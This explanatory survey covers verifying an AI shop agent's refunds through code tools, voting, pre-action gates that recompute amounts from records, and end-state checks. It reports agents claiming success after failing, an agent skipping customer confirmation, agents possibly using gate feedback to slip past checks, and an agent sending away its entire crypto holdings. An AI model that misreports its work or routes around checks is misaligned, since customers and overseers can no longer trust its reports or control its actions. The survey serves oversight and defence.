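This evidence comes from a handful of prompts to one model, and the tracing method captures only part of the computation. For the shop, the risk is greatest when the sum is hard and the agent has already seen a figure. The lamp sum is easy, so the agent would probably accurately report how it did the sum, showing one lamp at $40.00.

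Judging a finished sum also seems to be a separate skill from adding. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) took short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", put a wrong number in either the sum or the final answer, and gave them to four small open models. When the error was in the sum, the models judged between 61% and 99% of cases correctly, even though they only had to check the addition of single-digit numbers.

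Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produced the verdict. They found components in the middle layers that compare whether the numbers in the text match. The models mostly computed the actual sum in higher layers, after this comparison. When they fed information from the higher layers back into the lower ones, the models became much better at detecting errors, which is good evidence that the order of the layers was the problem.

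This kind of check is poorly suited to the lamp example, because the two numbers in "one lamp at $40.00, refund $40.00" match. However, the models were far smaller than those used in commercial agents, and they had to give a verdict without writing out any working. A model that writes out the sum first can use the result when it judges.

### Running the sum as code

How often a model miscalculates depends heavily on the calculation. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four open models scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple additions. The five small models that Bolton and colleagues tested got between 25% and 61% of multiplications right, with factors of up to three and four digits and no room for written working. All the models that Bie and colleagues tested without a code tool fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, which is longer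 than most refund amounts. Those models date from 2025 or earlier and were told to write only the answer.

Agents can avoid this weakness by writing a short program and having a computer run it. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without a code tool, and the version with the tool was the only system whose accuracy held up as the numbers got longer. It still made errors when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. A shop can prevent both by having its own software run the program and pass the output straight to the refund tool, so the agent never retypes the amount.

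The gains from code vary much more on questions about money. The table below covers Hiray and colleagues' questions and the hardest problems from *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025). Both teams compared models reasoning in writing with the same models writing a program. Answers within 0.2% of the right one are counted as correct.

| Questions | Model | Correct with written reasoning | Correct with a program |
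|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card agreements | GPT-5 | 70.4% | 72.4% |
| Credit card agreements | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 70.5% | 71.5% |
| Credit card agreements | GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 68.9% |
| Credit card agreements | Llama 3.3 70B | 62.0% | 70.9% |
| Hard finance problems | OpenAI o1 | 81.1% | 89.1% |
| Hard finance problems | GPT-4o | 65.6% | 83.6% |
| Hard finance problems | Llama 3.3 70B | 50.4% | 71.4% |

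The hard finance problems need about ten arithmetic operations each, so a program has a lot to get right. The credit card questions need only about four and are difficult because of the contract. Even with a program, GPT-5 got more than a quarter of the credit card questions wrong.

Most of the remaining errors are in the instructions the model writes for the computer. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviewed 100 errors by a system that writes programs. Of these, 84 were errors of logic, nine came from fetching the wrong facts, and seven came from faulty reference answers. In one of the logic errors, the program computed the signed difference between two values when the correct answer was the size of the change.

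Tang and colleagues' own review seems to contradict this, because they attributed to calculation 32 of 80 failures by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that was writing programs at the time. But their category includes errors in units, percentage format, rounding and sign. A program that returns 0.1 when the question asks for a percentage has calculated correctly but, in the terms used for the refund, has the wrong formula.

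For the lamp, the agent's program might multiply 1 by 40.00, and the computer would return exactly 40.00. A better program would read the price paid from the order database, but the agent would still choose the order, the item and the field.

The blog post *Never verify a result with the tool that produced it* (2026) recommends checking a result with a different mechanism from the one that produced it. In the post, a software developer describes suspecting that his own code was misreading a file. He ran the same file through an independent program and got a different, correct result, which showed that the fault was in his code. The advice works well for calculation errors, and a code tool counts as a different mechanism. But the developer's two programs read the same file, so they could have agreed on a wrong result if the file had been wrong.

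### Voting among several runs

Another way to reduce random errors is self-consistency, which means running the agent several times on the same task and taking the most common answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that the method raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points without further training in the work that introduced it.

Suppose that each run proposes a wrong refund 10% of the time and that the errors are independent. Among three runs, the chance that at least two are wrong is

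3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The majority is therefore wrong in at most 2.8% of cases. The true figure is lower because two wrong runs form a majority only if they propose the same amount. If the runs propose $36.00, $34.00 and $29.45, there is no majority, and the shop can pass the refund to a clerk.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* gives a more general formula, in which voting multiplies the error rate *e* by a factor that depends on the number of runs *m* and the correlation between their errors. If the errors are fully correlated, the factor is 1 and voting doesn't help. If they are independent, the factor is *e*^(*m*−1), which would reduce a 10% error rate to 0.1% with three runs. But 0.1% is the chance that all three runs are wrong, and a majority vote can fail when only two are, so the 2.8% figure is safer.

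If all three runs read the same wrong input, they all propose $40.00, and the error rate stays at 10%. Real errors are likely to be a mix of shared and independent ones. Suppose that in 8% of refunds the order page shows only list prices, so every run makes the same error, and that independent slips bring each run's total error rate to 10%. The majority of three runs is then wrong in up to about 8.1% of cases. Using a hundred runs would eliminate nearly all the errors from slips but leave the 8%.

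Voting can also reduce accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 64.8% of the time, and more runs push the figure towards 100%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared votes among 64 runs with single runs on hard science questions and found that voting lowered the expected accuracy of small models on most questions. Neither the level of agreement among a few runs nor the model's uncertainty about its next word predicted which questions were safe to vote on.

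*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a vote among three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.38 on a test of video questions, against 78.54 for a single ordinary call. When the vote was wrong, two or more of the runs tended to misread the video in the same way, such as by counting one person twice across two shots.

Reasoning models seem to be more prone to this. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) collected 74,944 answers across five benchmarks from models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on, so agreement among runs was weaker evidence that an answer was right. Weighting answers by the model's confidence didn't fix the problem. None of the 280 combinations of method,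 dataset and model reliably beat an unweighted vote.

A shop could try to overrule the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) compared three ways of doing so on competition mathematics: more reasoning by the same model, a program, and a second model. Each corrected some wrong answers but also replaced some right ones with wrong ones. A second model could improve on a weaker one, but the experiments did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone. Better selection among the existing answers could not fix every error, because the right answer was sometimes not among them. If every run starts from the lamp's list price, none produces $36.00, so no voting rule can select it.

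## How re-derivation works before an action runs

A program that opens the order can arrive at $36.00, which a vote among the agent's runs cannot do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) places the decisive check before a purchase, cancellation or refund, and suggests comparing the proposed action with authoritative records of price, policy, identity and inventory.

### The procedure

The check has eight steps:

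1. Receive the proposed action in structured form, as a tool call with named parameters.
2. Look up its premises in a fixed list for that type of action.
3. Take the identifiers, such as the order number, from the customer's original request or login session.
4. Read the source of truth with the checker's own credentials.
5. Compute the value that each premise concerns.
6. Compare it with the proposed value, within a stated tolerance.
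7. Return one of three verdicts: allow, block or cannot decide.
8. Tie the verdict to the exact parameters of the call.

Suppose the customer logged in to the shop's website and filled in a return form for one lamp, which created a return number. The agent then proposes the $40.00 refund, and the shop's software runs this check:

```
check_refund(call, request, session):
    ret   = returns.read(request.return_id)
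    order = orders.read(ret.order_id)
    past  = refunds.read(ret.item_id)
    if any read failed:                          CANNOT DECIDE

    if order.customer_id != session.customer_id: BLOCK
    if call.order_id != ret.order_id:            BLOCK
    if call.item_id  != ret.item_id:             BLOCK
    if the lamp has not arrived back:            BLOCK

    share = order.total_paid / order.total_list  # 94.95 / 105.50 = 0.90
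    paid  = order.list_price(ret.item_id) * share    # 36.00
    owed  = paid - past.total                    # 36.00 - 0.00 = 36.00
    diff  = call.amount - owed                   # 40.00 - 36.00 = 4.00

    if abs(diff) > 0.01:                         BLOCK
    ALLOW this call only, once, for 60 seconds
```

The customer, the order and the lamp all match. The checker computes $36.00, finds that the proposed amount is $4.00 too high, and blocks the call.

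The agent supplies only `call`. Everything else comes from the shop's own systems, and the check gets weaker with each part the agent supplies instead.

### Parts the agent should not supply

The agent has to propose the action, but it shouldn't decide whether that action gets checked. In the experiments by Reddy and colleagues, the software that runs the tools intercepts every call, and a call that a gate rejects never reaches the tool. If the agent instead had only a "check this refund" tool and an instruction to use it first, it could fail to use the tool, or check one amount and then submit another.

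*The ground truth, made executable* (Panayotov, 2026) describes a demonstration for banks in which an agent investigates mismatches between the bank's record of a trade and the other party's, and proposes closing those small enough to write off. The agent has a tool that runs the bank's policy on a case, but when it proposes a closure, a gate runs the policy again, because nothing guarantees that the model ran the check first, ran it on the right case or read the result correctly.

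The list of premises has to be fixed in advance, because an agent that overlooked the discount will probably overlook it again when asked what its refund depends on. *trajectory-judge* (2026) contains such a list for a retailer's refund agent. The agent must verify who the customer is, look up the order, read the policy for that item, confirm eligibility before moving money, and refund exactly the amount the eligibility check authorised. The paper gives the list to models that judge an agent's record, but a shop could turn most of it into code.

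A model can help write the list, as long as it finishes before the agent starts work. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into gates, using 40 model calls for each version of the policy. For an airline's policy, a model running on local hardware produced 10 rules and a leading commercial model produced 14, at a cost of $1.02. Agents did about equally well with either set of rules.

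Drafting the rules can also expose gaps in the policy that two clerks might fill differently without noticing. Panayotov's sample policy let the bank write off differences of up to $250. Questions from the model that drafted the specification showed that the policy didn't say what the limit meant for a trade in euros, or whether a small difference could be closed while somebody was still amending the trade.

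The identifiers determine which record the checker reads. Suppose the same customer bought the same lamp at full price last year, and the agent supplies that order's number. A checker that relies on this number will correctly compute $40.00 for the wrong order and allow the refund. Checking that the order belongs to the customer doesn't help, because both orders do. In Panayotov's demonstration, the policy check accepts only a case number, so it can't use an amount supplied by the model. He recommends that in production even the case number come from the program that runs the agent.

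*trajectory-judge* has a looser rule, under which every argument must come from the goal or from something the agent has already observed. An agent that had opened both orders could use either order number under this rule. If the customer writes only "I'm returning the lamp", the shop can use the login session to find the customer's open returns. If there is only one, the checker has the identifier it needs, but if there are several, someone has to ask the customer which one they mean.

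The records used in a check can easily be flawed while looking correct. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a ledger, a structured store that ordinary code fills with the results of the agent's successful lookups. A gate then tests proposed changes against the ledger. The model can't misquote a price to this gate, because the price comes straight from the tool. But the agent still decides what to look up, and the gate doesn't treat missing evidence as a violation unless a rule explicitly requires that evidence. If the agent never opened the refund history, the gate might therefore have no data to test a rule about earlier refunds against.

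Reddy and colleagues' gates avoid this problem by reading the current database directly. Giving the checker its own login also lets it read data that the agent can't. If the agent's account shows only list prices, a checker using the same account can read only list prices too. The checker's account needs only read permission.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

A checker that reads the right database can still get the premise wrong by computing it from the wrong field. Lobstar Wilde, an experimental trading agent that controlled its own cryptocurrency wallet, made an expensive mistake of this kind in February 2026. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, its developer, Nik Pash, gave it $50,000 to trade with. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and sent its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly sending small amounts of the token to people who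 asked for help.

One user asked for 4 SOL, another cryptocurrency, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent meant to send tokens worth about $300 but sent everything it held, worth about $441,000 at the time. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens for around $40,000.

Pash later explained publicly that an earlier session had crashed because a tool's name was too long. The agent restarted with its saved notes but without the conversation, so it had no record of the tokens it had received at the start. For the next gift, it bought a small amount, checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens, assumed they all came from the new purchase and sent them. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) says that the agent misinterpreted the request, but the entry's text is AI-generated and gives no technical cause. Pash's account is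 more detailed, but he is a developer describing his own mistake. The transfer is visible on the public blockchain.

On Pash's account, the balance was correct. A second program that read the balance again would have got 52 million and approved the transfer. The premise was that the agent had just bought these tokens, and the balance doesn't settle that. The record of the purchase would, as would a subtraction:

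amount bought = balance after the purchase − balance before it

A limit on the size of a gift would also have stopped the transfer, without re-deriving anything. But the limit would have to be in dollars, because the number of tokens is a poor measure of their value.

The lamp's list price corresponds to the balance. It is an accurate entry in the shop's database, so a checker that let the agent choose which field to check would read $40.00 and find no difference.

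### Comparing the two numbers

The refund check allows a one-cent difference because of rounding. If a $10.00 discount covers three equal items, each item's share is $3.33 and a cent is left over, so two correct programs can calculate refunds that differ by a cent.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes the comparison in more detail for numbers that a chatbot displays, using a chatbot that quotes official statistics as its main example. The data source attaches an identifier to every figure it returns. The model must write each number with the identifier of the figure it came from, and the program that displays the answer looks up the original figure and compares the two. The program adds a mark to the number only if they match. The model can't forge the mark by writing "verified" in its answer, because the program relies only on its own comparison.

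A match can mean exact equality, equality after rounding, or equality after conversion of units such as thousands. It can also mean a tolerance, as long as the text includes a word such as "about". The tolerance accepts a displayed value *v* for a reference value *v*\* if

|*v* − *v*\*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|*v*\*|)

where δ is a fixed allowance and ρ a proportional one. With ρ at 10% and no fixed allowance, a $36.00 refund can be off by $3.60, so $40.00 fails. At 12% the allowance is $4.32, and $40.00 passes. Rounding to the nearest ten dollars would also make the two amounts equal. An agent that could choose its own tolerance could therefore get almost any amount approved, so the shop has to set it.

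In one of Solatorio's examples, the source gives the Philippines' 2024 growth rate as 5.69201612823412% and the model writes 5.69%. Under the exact policy, the display flags the number with a warning. This is a false alarm for practical purposes, and users who see many false alarms may stop reading the warnings.

The method is a weaker check for actions than for text, because the model chooses which figure to cite. If the agent cites the lamp's list price, $40.00 matches it exactly and gets the mark. The method also covers only figures that appear directly in the source, and Solatorio leaves ratios and totals for later work. A shop that stores the total discount but not the price paid for each item would have no figure to compare with $36.00. The paper proves properties of the protocol but doesn't measure how often models write the identifiers or how many errors the marks expose.

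### Allow, block or cannot decide

A checker needs a third verdict for when facts are missing. The order database may time out, or the shop may have no rule for a currency. In Panayotov's demonstration, a case in a currency with no configured limit goes to a person, because comparing the amount with a dollar limit would be a guess.

A gate with only two verdicts has to assign one of them to these cases. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail-open, meaning that the call runs if a gate crashes, so that bugs in the gates wouldn't block valid calls. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but in the shop nobody would check refunds while the order database is down. A fail-closed gate stops the call on any error. A refund can usually wait an hour, so the shop should fail closed and send the case to a clerk. The agent shouldn't handle the third verdict itself, since it could treat a timeout as permission.

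*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a system with more options, in which a model reviews each change before the agent commits it. The model can keep the call, revise it, ask the customer a question, or block the call if the firm's records contradict it. Asking makes sense when only the customer knows the answer, such as which of two lamps they are sending back. Revising is riskier because the revised call is a new proposal that needs its own check.

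### Tying the verdict to the call

An approval for $36.00 must not work for $40.00. The simplest way to ensure this is to have one program check the call and then run that same call, so no approval passes through the agent.

Sometimes the checker and the tool belong to different organisations, for example when a payment company issues the refund. The payment company then needs to know exactly what the checker approved. The usual solution is a hash, a short code computed from the tool's name and all its parameters. Changing the amount from $36.00 to $40.00 changes the hash. The checker signs the hash along with the verdict, and the payment company recomputes the hash from the call it receives and refuses the call if the two differ.

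*The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026), an individual's draft with no official standing, proposes a standard format for such approvals. Each signed receipt contains a fingerprint of the claim the checker tested, the version of the decision rules, a fingerprint of those rules and an expiry time. The recipient works out the decision again from the signed contents and must halt if it finds any mismatch, a missing field or an expired date.

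Recomputing the decision from the receipt protects the recipient against a checker that applied its own rules incorrectly, but it doesn't recheck the fact. If the receipt records strong support for a false claim that the customer paid $40.00, the recipient will reach the same wrong decision as the checker. The claim also has to be specific, because a receipt for "this customer is owed a refund" would fit a refund of any size.

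An approval should also work only once. Otherwise, if the agent sends the same approved call twice, the shop pays $72.00. A new check would catch the second call, because by then the refund history includes the $36.00 refund and the amount owed is zero. The expiry time limits how much the records can change between the check and the payment.

Recording the version of the rules lets an auditor see later which limit applied to a case. In Panayotov's demonstration, the bank lowers its limit from $250 to $100, so a $120 difference that qualified for closure the day before no longer does. Cases that an analyst has already closed stay closed.

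### Binding authority and the VReAct pilot

A check can't reliably stop a wrong action if the agent can ignore the verdict. In VReAct, Afoud and Wu's design, the checker must be separate from the agent, which they call externality, and its verdict must be binding, which is the authority condition. The program that controls the loop enforces the verdict instead of passing it to the model as advice. Asking the agent "Are you sure?" fails both conditions. A second model whose comments go back to the agent as suggestions meets the externality condition but fails the authority condition.

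A pilot of 47 runs tested part of the design. The same small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, filled every role, and the task was to answer questions that require four linked facts. Without checks, the agent never answered and kept searching until it reached a step limit or the provider cut it off. With gates and no separate planning stage, it answered eight of ten correctly and declined the other two.

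Gates produced eight of the nine corrections, and model-based judges produced the other. A correction means that the checker rejected an answer and then accepted a different one, which may still be wrong. Gates rejected answers 24 times and judges three times, so a third of the rejections led to a correction in both cases. Judges had far fewer chances to reject answers because they were present in only one of the five setups.

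The pilot used only five questions, and the "ten" above are those five run twice. The second pass of the gated setup reproduced the first exactly, so the result is effectively four out of five. The setups with gates also had other safeguards, including one that stops the agent from repeating an identical search. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this safeguard alone may have prevented the endless searching.

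A more basic problem is that the pilot provides no evidence about wrong refund amounts. Its agents answered questions and changed nothing, and no run produced a confident wrong answer, the kind of error in the $40.00 proposal. The gates mostly checked form, such as whether an answer existed and had the right type, and none re-derived a fact from a source of truth. The pilot does provide some evidence that simple code can make a weak agent stop sensibly.

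### Blocking the call or replacing the number

Since the checker has already computed $36.00, it could put that number into the call and let it run. The customer would then get the right amount without the agent having to try again. Some payment systems go further and never let the model write such values. In *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026), code validates details such as a card number, stores them, and supplies them directly to the functions that need them. In *Agentic AI reliability*, the software vendor causaLens describes a similar rule in its product. The agent can't overwrite any fact that the business can compute itself, such as the result of a sanctions lookup.

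Replacing the number removes the agent from the calculation, and with it every error the agent could make there.

Replacing the agent's number with the checker's also removes the comparison between them. When the two numbers differ, at least one is wrong. Suppose the shop's discount applied only to the shade, so the customer paid the full $40.00 for the lamp, but the programmer who wrote the check spread the discount over the whole order. A checker that blocks mismatches will stop the agent's correct refund, and a clerk who looks into it may find the bug. If the checker instead replaces the agent's number, it will refund $36.00 every time until a customer complains.

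Silent replacement can also leave the customer with a payment that doesn't match what the agent promised, because the agent may have told the customer $40.00 before proposing that amount. And since a wrong amount sometimes results from a wrong order or item, correcting only the amount would hide the underlying mistake.

The shop can get most of both benefits by having the refund tool compute the amount and return it to the agent before anyone tells the customer. The agent can still state the amount it expected, and the shop can log any difference between the two amounts without using the agent's number for the payment.

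### What to tell the agent after a rejection

When a check rejects a call, the agent needs enough information to fix the call or give up. Panayotov returns the refusal as a tool error, which the model can read like any other failed call. When the gate built by Uddin and colleagues refuses a call, it either removes the call and reports the broken rule to the model, so that the model can revise, or ends the attempt. The gate never repairs the arguments or fetches missing records itself.

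Telling an agent why a gate rejected its action doesn't guarantee that the agent will recover. Reddy and colleagues also return a structured reason, and on the tasks where a gate rejected something, the agent's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so it still failed about two-thirds of the time. In the puzzle experiments by Stechly and colleagues, the content of the feedback added little outside Blocksworld.

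For the lamp, the message could be any of these:

- "Refund rejected."
- "Refund rejected: the amount is more than the customer paid for this item."
- "Refund rejected: the correct amount is $36.00."

The first encourages the agent to guess. The third gets the payment right fastest, but the agent will copy the number, so its agreement is no evidence that the checker's rule is correct. It also doesn't correct a misunderstanding that affects the rest of the conversation. The second sends the agent back to the order, where it may find the discount and notice what else it got wrong. The second would be a reasonable default for a shop that blocks. A shop that wants to give the agent the number might as well compute it inside the tool.

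Any informative message can also help the agent get past the gate. An agent told that $40.00 is too much for this lamp could look for another item on the account that cost $40.00 and propose refunding that instead. Taking the identifiers from the return form prevents this, because the checker compares the item in the call with the item the customer sent back.

The number of attempts needs a limit. Afoud and Wu give each level of checking a fixed budget of rejections, after which the system stops and reports which check rejected the attempt. In their pilot, a judge that reviewed the agent's plans rejected all five because they did not guarantee that one thing was the same as another. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so without a limit the agent could have revised forever. The shop could allow one retry and then call a clerk.

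### Measured effects on customer service agents

The most relevant measurements come from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and a program checks the outcome, including the final state of the database. The table shows how often agents completed a task with and without the added checks.

| Study | Setting | Agent's model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
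| Reddy and colleagues | Airline | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Uddin and colleagues | Airline | Kimi K2.5 | 69.0% | 74.0% |
| Uddin and colleagues | Retail | Kimi K2.5 | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| Uddin and colleagues | Retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 33.6% | 58.1% |
| Uddin and colleagues | Telecom | Kimi K2.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |
| Uddin and colleagues | Telecom | MiniMax M2.5 | 81.8% | 74.8% |

Reddy and colleagues provide the cleanest test of re-derivation, because their gates read the current database and change nothing else about the agent. One gate looks up whether a cancellation meets the airline's conditions. Another checks whether a baggage update charges correctly for bags, which is similar to the refund problem. GPT-4o mini gained 12.4 percentage points with the gates, and 12.3 in a second experiment with three times as many trials. They did not repeat the GPT-5.2 experiment in this way, and the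 uncertainty range for its result almost reaches zero.

They break the overall gain into two factors:

overall gain ≈ share of tasks where a gate rejects something × gain on those tasks

Gates rejected something on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points. That accounts for about 10 points (0.52 × 19.2) of the overall 12.4-point gain. The change on the other tasks could be chance. An agent that rarely makes the error a gate checks for will therefore gain little from it, however well the gate works.

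Nearly all the improvement came from the cancellation gate, which fired 161 times and was correct every time. Only 5% of the rejections by another of the four gates were correct. Both gates were deterministic programs that read the real database, so those properties alone don't make a gate accurate. The gates added little in a retail setting where the tools already enforced the shop's rules.

It is harder to tell how much the gate contributed to the results from Uddin and colleagues, because their system also shows the agent a summary of the records it has read. Success rose in retail, where Reddy and colleagues found little use for gates. It also rose for all three models tested in a small telehealth setting that had no gate. Both results suggest that much of the gain came from the summary. In telecom, single-attempt success fell for all three models. The customer can also change the records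 there, so the summary may have gone out of date, though this is only a guess.

*NOMOS* compares a gate with a verifier, a model that reads the conversation and decides whether to allow each change. The agent succeeded in all five attempts on 32.0% of airline tasks with the gate, and on 16.0% with a verifier that ran on a local model. Over 250 simulated conversations, the verifier needed 347 model calls, while the gate needed none and took about three microseconds per decision. When attackers tried to steer the agent, it attempted their call in 122 of 288 cases, and the gate refused it every time.

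### Errors the rule does not express

Afoud and Wu warn that a gate lets through any error its rule doesn't cover. Running the same code twice gives the same verdict, but that verdict can still be wrong. In their pilot, the agent once submitted the placeholder `finish[...]` as its answer. Every gate accepted it because it wasn't empty and broke none of the seven rules for answers.

*Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026), which uses gates to hide options that an agent can't carry out, calls this a one-sided guarantee. Passing the gate shows only that none of the conditions in the code currently fails. In the lamp example, the refund check would approve $36.00 even if the customer had returned a broken lamp and the shop's policy excluded broken goods, because the code doesn't check for damage.

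A rule can also be wrong about a situation that somebody anticipated. In one of Panayotov's cases, the difference is $180, within the $250 limit, but a correction to the trade is still pending in the bank's systems. The finished check sends the case to a person because the policy's owner decided that a pending correction outweighs a small difference. If the owner had decided the opposite, the check would have allowed the closure while the trade was still changing, and all the tests would have passed because they came from the same specification.

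In other cases, each fact passes its own check but the combination is wrong. Afoud and Wu describe a question about a navigator's son in which one step returned the wrong person. The gate passed the answer because it was of the right type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph, and later steps built on it. Separate checks of the lamp's price, the return and the customer's identity could fail in the same way if each lookup used a different order. The refund check therefore takes the order number from the return record and uses it for every lookup.

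Models are useful for finding these gaps before deployment. Afoud and Wu suggest running a model as a judge during development and writing a rule for every error it repeatedly catches. In their pilot, the judge flagged the placeholder that had passed all seven gates, and a new gate to catch it took three lines of code.

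## Checking after the action whether the reported work was done

After a gate allows a $36.00 refund, the call still has to reach the payment company, and the shop's software has to record the refund and close the return. Any of these steps can fail. The agent then tells the customer what happened, and its report can be wrong even if the refund it proposed was right.

| What happened | What the agent tells the customer | What the records contain |
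|---|---|---|
| Everything worked | "I've refunded your $36.00." | One refund, return closed |
| The payment company rejected the call | "I've refunded your $36.00." | No refund |
| The payment went through but the reply got lost, so the agent tried again | "I've refunded your $36.00." | Two refunds, $72.00 in total |
| The refund went through but the next step failed | "I've refunded your $36.00." | One refund, return still open |

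If the payment company's reply never arrived, the shop's refund history may not contain the first refund yet, so the gate may not stop the second one.

### The careful file transfer

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. A's disk may return bad data, software on either machine may garble it, the network may lose part of the file, or a machine may crash partway through. The programmer could try to make every step reliable, but other people wrote some of the software involved.

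The alternative is a single check at the end. Computer A stores the original file with a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. After the transfer, B reads the copy back from its own disk, computes the checksum again and sends it to A for comparison. The program marks the transfer complete only if the two checksums match, and otherwise starts again.

B reads the copy from its disk, not from memory, because the fault may have occurred when B wrote the copy to disk. The equivalent for the refund is to check the payment company's ledger instead of relying on the company's reply to the call.

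According to the end-to-end argument, only the programs at the two ends can fully check the result. A more reliable network means fewer retries, but the final check is still necessary. Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at MIT that checked data on every hop between gateways, the computers that linked its parts, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted operating system source files, and their owners had to compare them with old printed listings by hand.

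The paper makes a similar point about acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed every message it delivered, but this was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the receiving application could confirm that. Likewise, "accepted" from a payment tool may mean only that the request arrived, but an agent can easily report it as "refunded".

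Copying a file twice does no harm, but retrying a refund can pay the customer twice. Saltzer and colleagues note that a network can't recognise a duplicate if the application sends the request again, because the second request looks new. The shop should attach the return number to each refund and search the payment company's records for that number before trying again.

### Read-backs, counts and hashes

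Reading back the changed record is the check that takes the least work. It reveals a missing refund or a wrong amount, but not a second refund stored as a separate entry, so the shop also has to count the refunds for this return and confirm that there is exactly one.

Counting is more useful for large jobs. In the blog post *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right*, a developer checks the work of an agent that had cleaned up a folder of notes. He counted the deletions in the version-control record, opened four of the files the agent said it had kept, and compared eight rows of a new spreadsheet with the original notes. All three checks matched the agent's report.

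A count can be correct even when the agent has made mistakes. If the agent had deleted one file it should have kept and kept one it should have deleted, the total would still be 474. Small samples also often miss errors. If 10% of the spreadsheet's rows were wrong, eight rows chosen at random would all be correct 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If 1% were wrong, the developer would need to check about 300 random rows to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

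Before and after the cleanup, the developer could compute a hash of each file that should survive, then compare the hashes to detect a change to any byte. But this works only if someone knows exactly what the result should contain. A refund entry includes a transaction number and a time that the shop can't predict, so the shop has to compare the amount, the item and the return number separately.

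All these checks can miss work that no agent did. The same developer had eight agents convert different repositories in parallel, and each accurately reported success. None updated the project's shared tracking document, because each thought another might be editing it.

### Comparing the end state with the expected one

A more complete check compares the whole result with the result that should exist. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the forerunner of τ²-bench, scored customer service agents this way. In one task, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever saves more money. The correct outcome is a single change to the database, the return of the bottle. The agent must also tell the customer two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The score is

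*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

where *r*(action) is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and *r*(output) is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Otherwise each is 0. The agent can look up whatever it likes and phrase its messages in any way.

The method requires that only one outcome is correct. Yao and colleagues wrote the customers' instructions with this in mind and ran each retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. A shop has no such answer key, but it can construct one from the order before the refund and the call that the gate approved:

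expected state = state before the call + approved change

For the lamp, the expected state has one new refund of $36.00 and a closed return. The other lamp and the shade stay as they were, so the comparison would also catch a change that nobody requested. The comparison has to be limited to this order because other customers are changing the database at the same time.

The right end state doesn't prove that the agent behaved correctly. Yao and colleagues describe an agent that issues a return without the customer's confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy but produces the right database. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that a single check of the end state ignores efficiency and the quality of the conversation. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) contrasts τ-bench with ToolSandbox, which also checks for intermediate milestones and forbidden events. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*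 (Advani, 2026) cites a study by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench.

### Agents that report success after failing

Advani compared agents' claims with end states in 9,876 recorded τ²-bench conversations by agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The end state was wrong in 1,730 of them. In 616 of these failures, the agent's closing message claimed a completed action, which Advani calls false success. In another 753, the agent either handed the case to a person or admitted that it hadn't finished, and the rest were unclear. False success made up 36% of failures and about 6% of all conversations.

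The share of failures varied from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that tended to argue in its written reasoning that the action must have worked instead of checking. The share was just under half in the airline and retail settings but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the system's state independently. The customer's being able to check may discourage false claims, but Advani cautions that telecom was the only such setting and had only 15 cases.

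The figures probably include some truthful reports. Advani's program searched the closing messages of failed conversations for phrases such as "has been processed", and a human agreed with 91.5% of its labels in a sample of 200. But the program didn't check whether the reported action took place. If the shop's agent refunds $40.00 and says so, its report is true even though the end state is wrong.

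A second test used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, where agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". Using these entries avoids having to interpret phrases, but the models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani excluded agent designs that always wrote "success".

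A shop might ask another model to read each conversation and judge whether the agent finished the job. Advani tried this with five judge models and several prompts on τ²-bench. The best result was an AUROC of 0.64, not much better than guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent never saw, didn't help. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the job was done.

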